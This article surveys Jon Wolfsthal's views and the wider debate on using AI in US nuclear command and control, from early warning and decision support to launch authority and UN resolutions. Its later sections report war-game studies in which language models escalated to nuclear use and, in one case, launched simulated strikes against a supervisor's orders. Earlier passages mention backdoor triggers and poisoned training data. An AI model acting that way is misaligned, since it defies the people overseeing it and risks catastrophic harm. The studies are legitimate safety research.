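# Jon Wolfsthal on AI, Nuclear Command and Control, and Catastrophic Risk

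## Wolfsthal's career and how the United States controls its nuclear weapons

Jon B. Wolfsthal is an American specialist in nuclear arms control. He worked on nuclear policy in the White House under Barack Obama and later ran the global risk programme at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded in 1945 by builders of the first atomic bombs. He has publicly argued that people, not artificial intelligence (AI), must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He thinks governments should judge other uses of AI around those weapons one at a time, because some carry almost no risk and others a great deal. He also believes governments must act together on superhuman AI, meaning AI that surpasses people at essentially all mental tasks.

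Wolfsthal's background is in weapons and treaties, and none of his posts was in computing. The fullest public account of his career is the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Taps Jon B. Wolfsthal as New Director of Global Risk*. In 1995 and 1996 he was the US Department of Energy's on-site monitor at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. From 2009 to 2012 he advised Vice President Joe Biden on nuclear security and nonproliferation. He helped negotiate New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. He also worked on the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration's statement of what its nuclear weapons were for. From 2014 to 2017 he was senior director for arms control and nonproliferation at the National Security Council. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in its profile *Jon Wolfsthal*,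 calls him the most senior White House official on nuclear policy in those years.

These jobs partly explain Wolfsthal's views. He helped guide US nuclear targeting, so he knows that a president in a crisis chooses from options that other people have prepared. That is probably why his concern about AI extends well beyond the launch order itself. His jobs also clearly explain his belief in agreements between rivals. He worked on one, New START, and as a monitor at Yongbyon he did the kind of checking that such agreements depend on.

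After leaving government, Wolfsthal became a senior adviser to Global Zero, a group that campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. In 2022 he joined the State Department's International Security Advisory Board, according to his Federation of American Scientists staff biography. He also sits on the Science and Security Board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. That board sets the Doomsday Clock, a yearly symbolic estimate of how close humanity is to catastrophe, according to the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026).

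He joined FAS in October 2023 and left early in 2026, though the exact date is not public. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026), issued on 27 January, still lists him as director in its biographies. The Point, an Australian news site, called him "outgoing" on 20 February in *AUKUS, alliances and a world sliding back toward nuclear brinkmanship* (2026). By March, FAS was thanking its "former Director" in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). His current work is not public either. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists him as an adjunct senior fellow in its profile *Jon B. Wolfsthal*, but the profile still places him at Global Zero, so it is poor evidence of what he does now.

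Wolfsthal has written about eight pages on AI. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) commissioned two short papers for a workshop on 27 February 2025 and published them that June in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). He wrote one with Oliver Stephenson, who worked on AI policy at FAS. It defines the terms and maps where AI and nuclear command meet. In the other, which he wrote alone, he argues that experts should start from the uses nearly all of them would reject. Beyond these papers, he has made remarks to reporters and endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares against building superhuman AI. AI has not become his main subject. In February 2026 he gave a long podcast interview on nuclear danger, and The Point's account of it covers treaties, weapons testing and alliances but does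 not mention AI.

Much related material is easy to mistake for Wolfsthal's. The June 2025 volume also includes a summary of comments by about thirty workshop participants and a paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI and paid for the workshop. Wolfsthal ran the programme that organised the workshop, but the participants' opinions are their own. The Doomsday Clock statements are the collective work of a board he belongs to.

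### The system behind the weapons

The United States has more than 3,700 nuclear weapons. It controls them through the sensors, links, procedures and people that connect them to the president, which are together called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Wolfsthal and Stephenson call NC3 a system of systems and say it contains more than 250 separate programmes. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the Air Force alone owns over 100 of them.

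Engineers and officers hold this machinery to a two-part standard called "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president, or the president's legal successor, properly orders their use, and must never go off or be used otherwise. Meeting one requirement can make the other harder to meet. A lock that stops a rogue crew from firing can also fail when a genuine order arrives. A force that can fire within minutes helps meet the "always" requirement, but it leaves less time to discover that an alarm was false.

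AI can help meet one half of the standard while undermining the other. Software that gets a message through enemy jamming helps the weapons work on command, but it weakens the "never" half if an attacker can trick it into accepting a forged message. Some applications may help with both halves, and Wolfsthal and Stephenson think that predictive models may already be strengthening control and lowering the risk of accidental use.

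They divide the work of NC3 into five functions, following a 2019 report by the nuclear policy scholar Jeffrey Larsen. Two of these, force management and planning, take place mostly in peacetime. Force management covers assigning, maintaining and training the forces, keeping them ready and ordering them to disperse. Planning means drawing up war plans in advance so that leaders lose as little time as possible in a crisis, though planners may also have to adapt the plans during one. Situation monitoring is continuous and includes gathering intelligence on friendly and enemy forces, warning of an attack, and assessing what the attack is. In decision-making, senior political and military leaders assess the situation, consult each other and consider whether to use nuclear weapons. Force direction means accurately transmitting the resulting orders, including an order to stop.

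Shanahan, unlike the FAS paper, distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from NC3. In US doctrine, the five functions belong to NC2, the president's exercise of authority, while NC3 is the means of carrying them out: facilities, equipment, communications, procedures and people. The distinction affects the argument about whether AI is already in NC3, because an intelligence tool may be outside every official NC3 programme and still shape what the president hears.

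### From alarm to launch order

Suppose Russia launches missiles from silos at the United States. A land-based missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive. The times here are round figures for illustration, because the real procedures are secret and the timings vary with the launch site.

About a minute after launch, infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines. Computers on the ground use the signal to track the missiles and estimate how many there are and where they are heading. AI could be used at the first step, to distinguish a missile's plume from a space launch, a fire or sunlight glinting off cloud.

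Crews at the warning centres then check that the sensors are working and state how confident they are. They also wait for radar, because the United States requires two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics to show an attack before officers treat it as confirmed. Specialists call this dual phenomenology. Satellites detect heat, while ground radars detect radio waves reflected by the missile itself. Sunlight that fools an infrared detector returns no radar echo, and a radar fault does not create a false heat signal on a satellite. Waiting for radar takes time because radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon, and one launched from Russia comes into view perhaps ten minutes into its flight.

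A second possible use of AI is software that merges the two streams into a single judgement. It might well be faster than a crew. But the check is useful only while the two channels fail independently, and one model reading both would create a way for both to fail at once. The rule also does not bind the president, who could act on the satellite report alone.

By about minute twelve, officers have connected the president, the president's advisers and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, in one conference. The president hears what the sensors show and receives a menu of strike options developed over years of planning. AI could summarise the intelligence for this conference, infer what the adversary intends, or rank the options. Such tools are decision support, meaning they inform or advise leaders without deciding for them. AI could also have helped to write the menu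 earlier, under far less time pressure.

The president has eight to ten minutes to decide whether to launch American land-based missiles before the incoming ones land at minute thirty. Crews need several minutes to receive the order, authenticate it and carry it out, with some margin for error, so the order must go out by about minute twenty or twenty-two. A missile from a submarine close to the American coast might arrive in only ten to fifteen minutes, and the warning and the conference would use up nearly all of that time.

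This time pressure exists only if the president wants to fire before the attack lands, a choice known as launch on warning. Shanahan says leaders would have "mere minutes" in that case, but might have days or weeks in other crises. The president could wait, because American submarines at sea could retaliate after an attack, but might then lose the missiles in the silos.

To order a launch, the president confirms his or her identity with a code, and the order goes to the crews as a short encrypted message. The crews check it against their own codes and launch the missiles, which nobody can call back. AI could route the message around damaged links or help verify that it is genuine. In the most extreme case, an automated system could issue the order itself, which Wolfsthal rules out.

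AI could also be used in many ways outside these thirty minutes. The Federation of American Scientists reported that participants at its February 2026 roundtable identified eight areas of the nuclear enterprise where AI could be used. These were the five functions plus communications, maintenance, and research and development, where AI might help simulate how warheads age. Participants considered research among the less risky areas and decision support potentially an extreme risk.

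### The kinds of AI and which are in use

The risk from any of these openings depends a good deal on the software. Traditional programs follow if/then rules written by people, so an engineer can read the rule and find out why the alarm sounded. Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from large amounts of data, and Wolfsthal and Stephenson stress that these systems can therefore act in ways their designers did not foresee. Even experts often cannot say why such a system produced a particular output.

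Wolfsthal and Stephenson divide machine learning into predictive and generative AI. Predictive systems classify, forecast or spot anomalies. They might find missile launchers in satellite images or flag unusual early-warning data. There are no real examples from which a model could learn the gravest task, recognising a nuclear attack, so developers would have to train it on test flights, space launches and simulations. Generative systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce new text, audio or video. Nuclear forces might use them to write training scenarios or, much more controversially, to recommend military action. Wolfsthal and Stephenson expected the line between the two kinds to blur as developers built agents that plan and act over many steps. Such agents are now in ordinary commercial use.

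The best-documented AI in NC3 is rule-based, or "classic", AI, which is also the oldest kind. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2025 workshop, the United States uses it at several points in its nuclear forces, for example to combine data from several command centres for early warning. The summary also describes the government as "likely exploring" machine learning, but this is only an informed guess. In their own paper, Wolfsthal and Stephenson write that the military has for years used narrow AI tools on signals intelligence and early-warning data, both inside and outside NC3. They do not specify how many of those tools learn from data, and they found the public reporting on generative AI unclear.

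In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Some of the disagreement is over what counts as AI, since NC3 already contains rule-based software but may not contain modern machine learning. Shanahan was also referring only to direct integration, and thought AI would almost certainly spread through adjacent systems. Still, his claim about intentions looks too strong. His own article quotes General Anthony Cotton, who as commander of Strategic Command told senators in March 2025 that it "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate decision-making", though always under human authority. Cotton was stating an intention to use AI, although the quote doesn't specify which systems he meant.

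Old equipment currently limits the use of newer kinds of AI in NC3. Workshop participants with government experience described much of the existing hardware as badly outdated, and the Federation of American Scientists concluded that a large part of NC3 could not immediately support modern AI in operations. The United States is replacing that equipment, and Wolfsthal and Stephenson say AI could then become part of core NC3 systems by default, without anyone choosing it, as ordinary computing comes to rely on AI for basic functions.

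## Why he says machines must not decide to launch

Wolfsthal has not written a full case against letting machines launch nuclear weapons. In his papers for the June 2025 Federation of American Scientists volume, he starts from the rule that they must not, so readers have to piece together his reasons. There are four, and some would hold up better than others if AI greatly improved.

He and Stephenson write that machines cannot feel or understand what their decisions would do to people and societies, and that this must be "a primary factor" in thinking about AI and nuclear systems. They seem to mean that a decision to kill millions must be made by someone to whom those deaths matter. If AI became highly reliable, only the claim about feeling would clearly hold. A very capable system might predict casualties and famine better than any adviser, and it would then be hard to deny that it understood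 the consequences in some practical sense. The deaths might still not matter to it. Whether that should rule it out is a moral question, and someone who cares only about outcomes might prefer the machine if it made fewer mistakes.

Accountability is a stronger reason. Wolfsthal and Stephenson call the ability to trace decisions to responsible officials a hallmark of nuclear operations, and they view anything that might dilute it with "great caution and concern". Voters can remove a president and a court martial can try an officer, but no comparable sanction exists for a model, even a perfectly reliable one. The president who switched the system on would be responsible for what it does, but would be answering for a policy adopted perhaps years earlier, and nobody would have judged that the particular attack called for that response.

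Another reason the two men give is that AI can fail in unforeseen ways. Changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice can cause a model to make mistakes. An attacker can corrupt its training data or plant a hidden trigger that makes it behave harmfully. Models often do badly when conditions differ from those in their training, and AI agents sometimes follow an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose.

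Highly reliable AI would remove this premise by definition, but someone would first have to show that the AI was reliable. If a system runs for *n* years without a false launch, and each year carries the same independent risk, the record shows with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 years without a false launch. Simulations could supply those years, but only if they resembled real nuclear crises closely enough, and there is very little real experience to check them against. The same difficulty applies to a proposal in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, for states to set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch.

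The last reason is that experts agree. In his solo paper, Wolfsthal compares nuclear debates to theology because familiar camps take familiar sides, and he says the debates become more constructive when people discuss particular applications. His clearest example of a use that would worry nearly everyone is giving AI the authority to fire. This agreement suggests that governments could achieve a ban, though it does not prove that a ban is right. The agreement might not last as AI improves, since some of these experts probably object because they think the technology is unreliable.

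Accountability is therefore the best reason for a permanent ban. The argument that machines may fail in unforeseen ways is very strong today, but it depends on the limits of current machines and testing methods.

### What governments have promised

Wolfsthal sees similar agreement among governments. The United States, Britain, France and China have all said that people should control nuclear decisions, and he sees signs that Russian officials agree, though Russia has not joined the diplomatic initiatives. The promises vary in scope. The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the wording of the British–French and American–Chinese statements. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the heading of the American statute.

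| Commitment | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | Executive policy, which a later administration can replace |
| British and French statement | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Declared national policy |
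| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, 16 November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political statement, with no means of verification |
| Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Nuclear safeguards, including weapon functions, the validation of orders, and "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision | Enacted, but under the heading "Sense of Congress" |

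The American, British and French policies are the broadest because they include the word "informing". Warning and advice inform a decision, so the policies, read strictly, require people to stay involved well before anyone gives an order. Biden and Xi promised human control only of the decision itself. Shanahan cites their agreement as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch, but its wording does not mention execution.

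Section 1638 mostly protects the steps after a president has decided. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, goes too far in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* when it says the measure "ensures" AI will strengthen human decision-making. A "sense of Congress" normally expresses an opinion and creates no duty. The policy sentence Wolfsthal and Stephenson quote says only that AI "should not" compromise safeguards, and it contains no penalty. Still, a president cannot repeal a statute alone, so the principle is somewhat harder to discard than a posture review.

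### When a person approves but a machine informs

These promises also depend on "effective control," and Wolfsthal writes that it is not fully clear what that means or at what point AI in NC3 would erode such control.

Suppose one model merges the satellite and radar data and shows forty missiles in flight. It also summarises the intelligence, infers that the enemy intends to destroy the American silos, and ranks one retaliatory strike first among the options. The president studies the screen for six minutes, asks two questions that an aide answers from the same screen, and then gives the code.

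A person made the decision, so the United States has kept the promise that Biden made with Xi. People also carried out the order, in line with section 1638. But it is hard to call this effective control, because if the model was wrong, nothing in the room could have revealed the mistake, and the president would have approved the same strike even if there had been no missiles.

Presidents have always relied on what other people tell them, but those people draw on separate sources, and a president can ask them how they know. Effective control therefore probably requires at least one source of information that does not pass through the model, and enough time to use it. Other definitions of effective control are possible, and Wolfsthal does not offer his own. His paper with Stephenson ends with questions for the workshop, including when reliance on AI begins to compromise human control.

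In the same volume, Aguirre warns that people could remain in a loop they no longer control or even fully understand, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. In September 2026, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the human-in-the-loop principle was necessary but insufficient and had no agreed definitions. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group.

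### Three challenges to the ban

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American writers on deterrence, want the United States to build an automated retaliation system. They are defending the "always" side of the always/never standard. They worry that newer missiles could leave a president too little time to respond, which might tempt an enemy to strike in the hope of escaping retaliation. They think a system certain to retaliate would remove that temptation.

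The Soviet Union built a partly automated system of this kind, called Dead Hand or Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, describe how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If there was no link, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker, leaving the last step to a person.

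The best reply to Lowther and McGiffin is that a country can protect its ability to retaliate while leaving the launch decision to people. American submarines at sea could fire after an attack, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Delegation has its own dangers, but an officer can doubt an alarm. A fully automated system might make retaliation a little more certain, but it would add a new risk of starting a war by mistake every day it was running.

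Wolfsthal does not make this reply himself. He and Stephenson cite Lowther and McGiffin only to show that some analysts favour delegating nuclear decisions to machines. The Federation of American Scientists workshop summary comes closer to an answer when it recommends comparing any AI proposal with changes in doctrine or organisation, or with simpler technology, that might achieve as much at lower risk.

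In August 2026, Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argued in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that automation could make nuclear threats more believable, although they did not recommend automated launch. A threat to attack a nuclear-armed country is ordinarily hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite ruin. That prospect would not deter a computer programmed to fire if foreign troops cross a line. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken can convince the other driver that he won't swerve by throwing his steering wheel out of the window. This argument is awkward for Wolfsthal, because he objects to machines on the grounds that they cannot feel the consequences, and that same indifference makes the threat believable.

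They tested the idea on British members of parliament and on two representative samples of the British public. Respondents read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian warning to NATO countries not to help. The researchers randomly varied the warning, so some people read an ambiguous threat, some an explicit nuclear threat, and some an explicit threat that an automated system would carry out.

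Explicit nuclear threats were more credible and more effective than ambiguous ones, but the evidence for automation is weaker than the 2026 article suggests. In that article, Schwartz and Horowitz report without qualification that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down. In their 2025 paper, they call the evidence for an advantage over other explicit threats "somewhat inconsistent" across the three studies. They also found that, compared with an ambiguous threat, an automated one made the public see the threatening country as more dangerous and raised support for military spending. In a real crisis, the threatening government would also have to convince its enemy that there was no hidden off switch.

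Even if such threats work, they do so by raising the risk of a war that nobody chose, which the "never" half of the standard forbids. The government most willing to run that risk would gain the advantage, which is a good reason for a ban that binds rivals too. Wolfsthal's papers do not discuss threats backed by automated launch, but he does consider another route to nuclear coercion. He writes that AI-driven targeting could make the United States seem more able to destroy much of a rival's nuclear arsenal in a first strike, and that the country might then use its remaining weapons to blackmail that rival. The British survey does weaken his argument from agreement, because experts may agree on a rule that some government has a motive to break.

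P. W. Singer, a writer on military technology, thinks the ban accomplishes little because no leader would delegate a launch anyway. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that politicians do not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that autocrats are even less likely to. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can authorize a launch. Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. He thinks Biden and Xi agreed easily because neither would ever have considered delegating the decision. He would rather focus on arms racing, miscalculation and weapons that leave people less time to decide.

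Singer is probably right about a healthy leader in peacetime. But Soviet leaders accepted Dead Hand because it would matter only if they were dead or cut off, and a leader can want a machine to act then while insisting on making every other decision personally. A ban also does little harm if nobody wants to break it, and it would give other governments grounds to object if someone tried. That part of the reply is not in Wolfsthal's papers. He would probably accept much of the rest of Singer's case, since he presents launch authority as the easy example and moves straight on to harder ones, such as software that infers an enemy's intentions.

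### The UN vote and the search for a binding rule

Nobel laureates and nuclear experts met at the University of Chicago from 14 to 16 July 2025, the month after Wolfsthal's papers appeared. The hosts included the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. According to Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025), the panels covered AI in nuclear command and calls for enhanced human control and two-person rules. The University of Chicago reported that 13 laureates and 40 nuclear experts issued the final declaration. According to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026), the declaration included a call for more dialogue between states on the scientific, legal and military implications of AI.

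On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding human control and oversight of NC3 systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The Assembly also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The resolution does not bind states, but it is much broader than the Biden–Xi statement because it covers the whole command system.

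The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

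Three of the six nuclear-armed opponents had already promised human control, so the vote does not show that all the opponents want automated launch. They may have objected to the resolution's breadth, its language on disarmament or the idea of answering to the UN. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI, which Britain and France neither opposed nor abstained on, so they probably objected to something in the nuclear text. The American delegation complained about a "global governance regime", but according to Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it was explaining its vote on the broader resolution.

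Proposals in 2026 aimed at firmer commitments. At the Federation of American Scientists roundtable in February, participants suggested that leading AI companies set their own red lines against the use of their systems in launch authority. In July more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attended a second assembly, near Rome. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, but does not define "reckless", so negotiators would face much the same difficulty as with "effective control". The document also urges states to lengthen decision time and move away from launch on warning, which would weaken the main argument for automation.

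Kimball makes the most detailed proposal. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to commit, ideally in a binding agreement, to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. They would also discuss automated "firebreaks", technical barriers that block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Military officials would report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. These reports and audits would be a first step toward verifying such an agreement, a problem Wolfsthal and Stephenson left open in 2025.

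The nuclear powers, whose signatures matter most, have shown little interest. In early December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for human control over nuclear weapons at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

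## AI in warning, planning and advice to leaders

Wolfsthal builds on the agreement about launch authority to propose a method for judging other uses of AI. In his solo paper, he suggests that analysts start with the uses that "most, if not all, informed observers" think carry unacceptable or unknowable risks, rather than ask whether AI in NC3 is good or bad or try to grade every NC3 programme. They could then look for lasting ways to keep those uses out of nuclear operations and debate the rest case by case.

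His scale runs from no risk through low and high risk to risk that nobody can estimate. He and Stephenson treat that uncertainty as a reason for caution in itself. Countries may rate the same use of AI differently, because a tool that looks stabilising to its owner can frighten a rival.

Predictive maintenance is one of the safer uses of AI. The software uses fault records and readings from a missile's components, such as temperature or vibration, to estimate which part will fail next. If it is wrong, technicians replace a good part or overlook a bad one, and ordinary inspections can still catch the mistake. Wolfsthal thinks even analysts who dislike automation in nuclear operations would have little objection to this use.

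Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop of February 2025 also worried more about outputs that feed rapid decisions, which nobody has time to check, than about outputs that people can check. They therefore ranked planning, targeting and decision support as riskier than maintenance. They counted early warning as a low-stakes use, but they were describing rule-based software that combines data streams. At the February 2026 roundtable, the Federation heard that using AI to merge early-warning data might make an accident more likely. A function can evidently become riskier when its software changes, so a fixed list of approved functions would soon go out of date.

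The method is also less useful for the middle of the scale, where most real proposals fall. Except on launch authority, Wolfsthal mostly raises questions about his examples without reaching a conclusion.

### Labels, predictions and confirmations

In one of Wolfsthal's examples, software scans satellite images of a missile base, finds what looks like fuelling, and displays a label for a commander. The label could be a green box reading "missile fueling identified" or a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". The red label adds a guess about intent to the observation, and the guess may be wrong because crews can also fuel missiles for an exercise. Software that identifies fuelling correctly every time could still push a leader toward war, because accuracy tests do not measure the effect of the label's colour and wording.

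Wolfsthal also worries about using AI to infer an adversary's intentions. For example, a model could be trained on everything Vladimir Putin or Xi Jinping has said and written. A president would describe a possible American move, and the model would predict the most likely response, perhaps with a probability. But leaders bluff and choose their words for an audience, so a model could imitate Putin's speeches perfectly and still misjudge his decisions. Neither man has made enough decisions in nuclear crises to test the probabilities against.

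*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a failure of this kind in a simulated crisis between language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened stronger action than it took. Based on this pattern, Google's Gemini 3 Flash predicted on the final turn that GPT-5.2 would stop at an all-out conventional effort, but GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign.

AI could also serve as one of the two confirmations that officers require before they treat an attack as real. The system would take in raw sensor data and return a verdict, which officers would set beside the verdict from the other sensor. Some invented numbers show what could go wrong. Let the chance of a real attack on a given night be one in a million. Let each system detect 99% of real attacks and raise a false alarm on one quiet night in 10,000. After a single alarm, the probability of a real attack is

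0.99 × 10⁻⁶ / (0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴) ≈ 1%.

A second alarm from an independent system raises the chance of a real attack to about 99%. But the two systems might share a weakness, perhaps because engineers tuned both on the same simulated attacks. If half of one system's false alarms were matched by a false alarm from the other, two alarms would mean only about a 2% chance of a real attack, though the officers would see the same two alarms in both cases.

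At the high-risk end, AI would advise the president directly. It would take in intelligence, war plans and the state of the forces, and return options with reasons for preferring some. Wolfsthal asks how a president should weigh that advice against the views of generals and civilian officials. Congress has often confirmed or promoted those people, which makes them part of American checks and balances, and no AI system has that standing. He leaves open whether leaders should use such advice at all.

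Wolfsthal's main worry was that somebody would insist on automating parts of the nuclear command and control system and create "vulnerabilities that an adversary can exploit", as he told Wired in August 2025 in remarks quoted in PC Gamer's *I don't know what it means to have a Manhattan Project*. He also feared that AI would produce recommendations that people were not equipped to assess. Both dangers could arise even if AI had no authority to launch weapons. For example, an enemy who cannot forge a launch order might still fool the software that interprets satellite images.

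### Finding submarines and planning a disarming strike

Two of Wolfsthal's examples depend mainly on how AI affects a rival's confidence. In one, China sends out large numbers of underwater drones and uses AI to combine their data with models of ocean movement, temperature and submarine sounds to estimate where American missile submarines are. The system could fail by following a decoy or losing a submarine in noisy water, but it would be most dangerous if it worked, because a country that relies on hidden submarines to retaliate would no longer be sure that they would survive. Shanahan gives the same warning, and *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also examines the threat to countries' ability to strike back.

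This example shows a limit of Wolfsthal's method, which is that agreeing a system is dangerous does not lead governments to give it up when each of them wants the advantage. Strategists can easily agree that such a system is destabilising, but he admits that it is hard to imagine a president telling the Navy to stop improving its ability to find Russian or Chinese submarines.

His other example is an AI-planned "splendid strike", a disarming first strike backed by missile defences. Mobile missiles make this difficult because they move after a satellite has found them. AI could use new images and other intelligence to update the target list and reassign weapons within minutes. The strike could still fail badly. If a rival has 100 mobile missiles and each has an independent 95% chance of being destroyed, an average of five would survive, and the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰,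 or about 0.6%.

Those odds might deter an American president, but a rival cannot know the true figure and may assume the worst. Participants in the 2026 roundtable feared that a country in this position might use its weapons early to avoid losing them. The New Republic, drawing on government documents and contracting records, has argued that the debate about humans in the loop neglects "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before they take off.

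### What Petrov had that a president might lack

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system indicated American missile launches. He judged the warning false and did not report an attack. Aguirre uses the case in the June 2025 volume to show how hard it is for a person to decide that the machines are wrong.

Petrov had information besides the alarm that gave him reason to doubt it. The World Economic Forum (2018) recounts that his screen showed only five missiles, which made no sense as the opening of a nuclear war, and that technicians could not find them on radar or through telescopes. In effect, he reasoned as in the calculation above: a five-missile attack was very unlikely to begin with, and the independent evidence did not support it.

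The Petrov case is good evidence that a person with separate information can stop a mistake, but weaker evidence that a person usually will, because it involves one officer on one night and people remember it because he was right. An advocate of AI could plausibly add that a well-designed system might have flagged the oddly small attack. But a system that discounted the missing radar returns would have been worse than the crude alarm Petrov faced.

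Workshop participants noted considerable research on automation bias, including findings that people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. They also worried that operators who rely on machines lose the skills they need to challenge the machines' output. Time pressure appears to increase this reliance, and Kimball adds that AI output often sounds confident when it is wrong. Aguirre notes that sceptical people may make the opposite mistake and ignore good analysis from a machine. Much of this evidence comes from other fields, so any estimate of how strongly the bias would affect a president in a nuclear crisis is a guess.

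### Simulated wars

Researchers can observe what the AI would advise. Jacquelyn Schneider, who works on war games at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, helped run an early set of experiments, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Language models played the leaders of eight invented countries over fourteen simulated days. Each country chose from 27 kinds of action, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. All five models the researchers tested escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons.

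Those models are now old, and the researchers warned that their prompts probably affected the results. The problem has not clearly been solved in newer models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes similar findings from 2025 for twelve later models, including simulated nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

People escalate too, so it is important to compare the models with them. Schneider also worked on *Human vs. Machine* (2024), which compared language models with national security experts in a game about a US-China conflict. The two groups' choices matched on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers asked them to simulate a discussion among the players or just to state what a team would do.

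Payne's King's College London study had the most alarming results. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 played 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

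GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The difference is directly relevant to launch decisions, but Payne used deadlines only in certain scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from the effect of those scenarios' stories.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Models reached it three times, twice because a random accident rule raised a lesser nuclear choice to the maximum. The games also had winners and losers, and some prompts told a leader that the opportunity might not come again, which probably encouraged boldness. In AI Frontiers, Singer dismisses such studies as hypothetical. Payne agrees that his scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. His results are still relevant to advice, since a leader might ask a model the same questions.

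Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI asked eight AI models to recommend a course of action to a named country in scenarios written by experts (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*). They put every prompt to each model five times, shuffling the options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers.

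The gap between under 2% and 95% is so large mainly because Payne counted whole games, in which a conflict could build over dozens of turns against an opponent, while Jensen and colleagues counted answers to individual questions. Neither figure predicts how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

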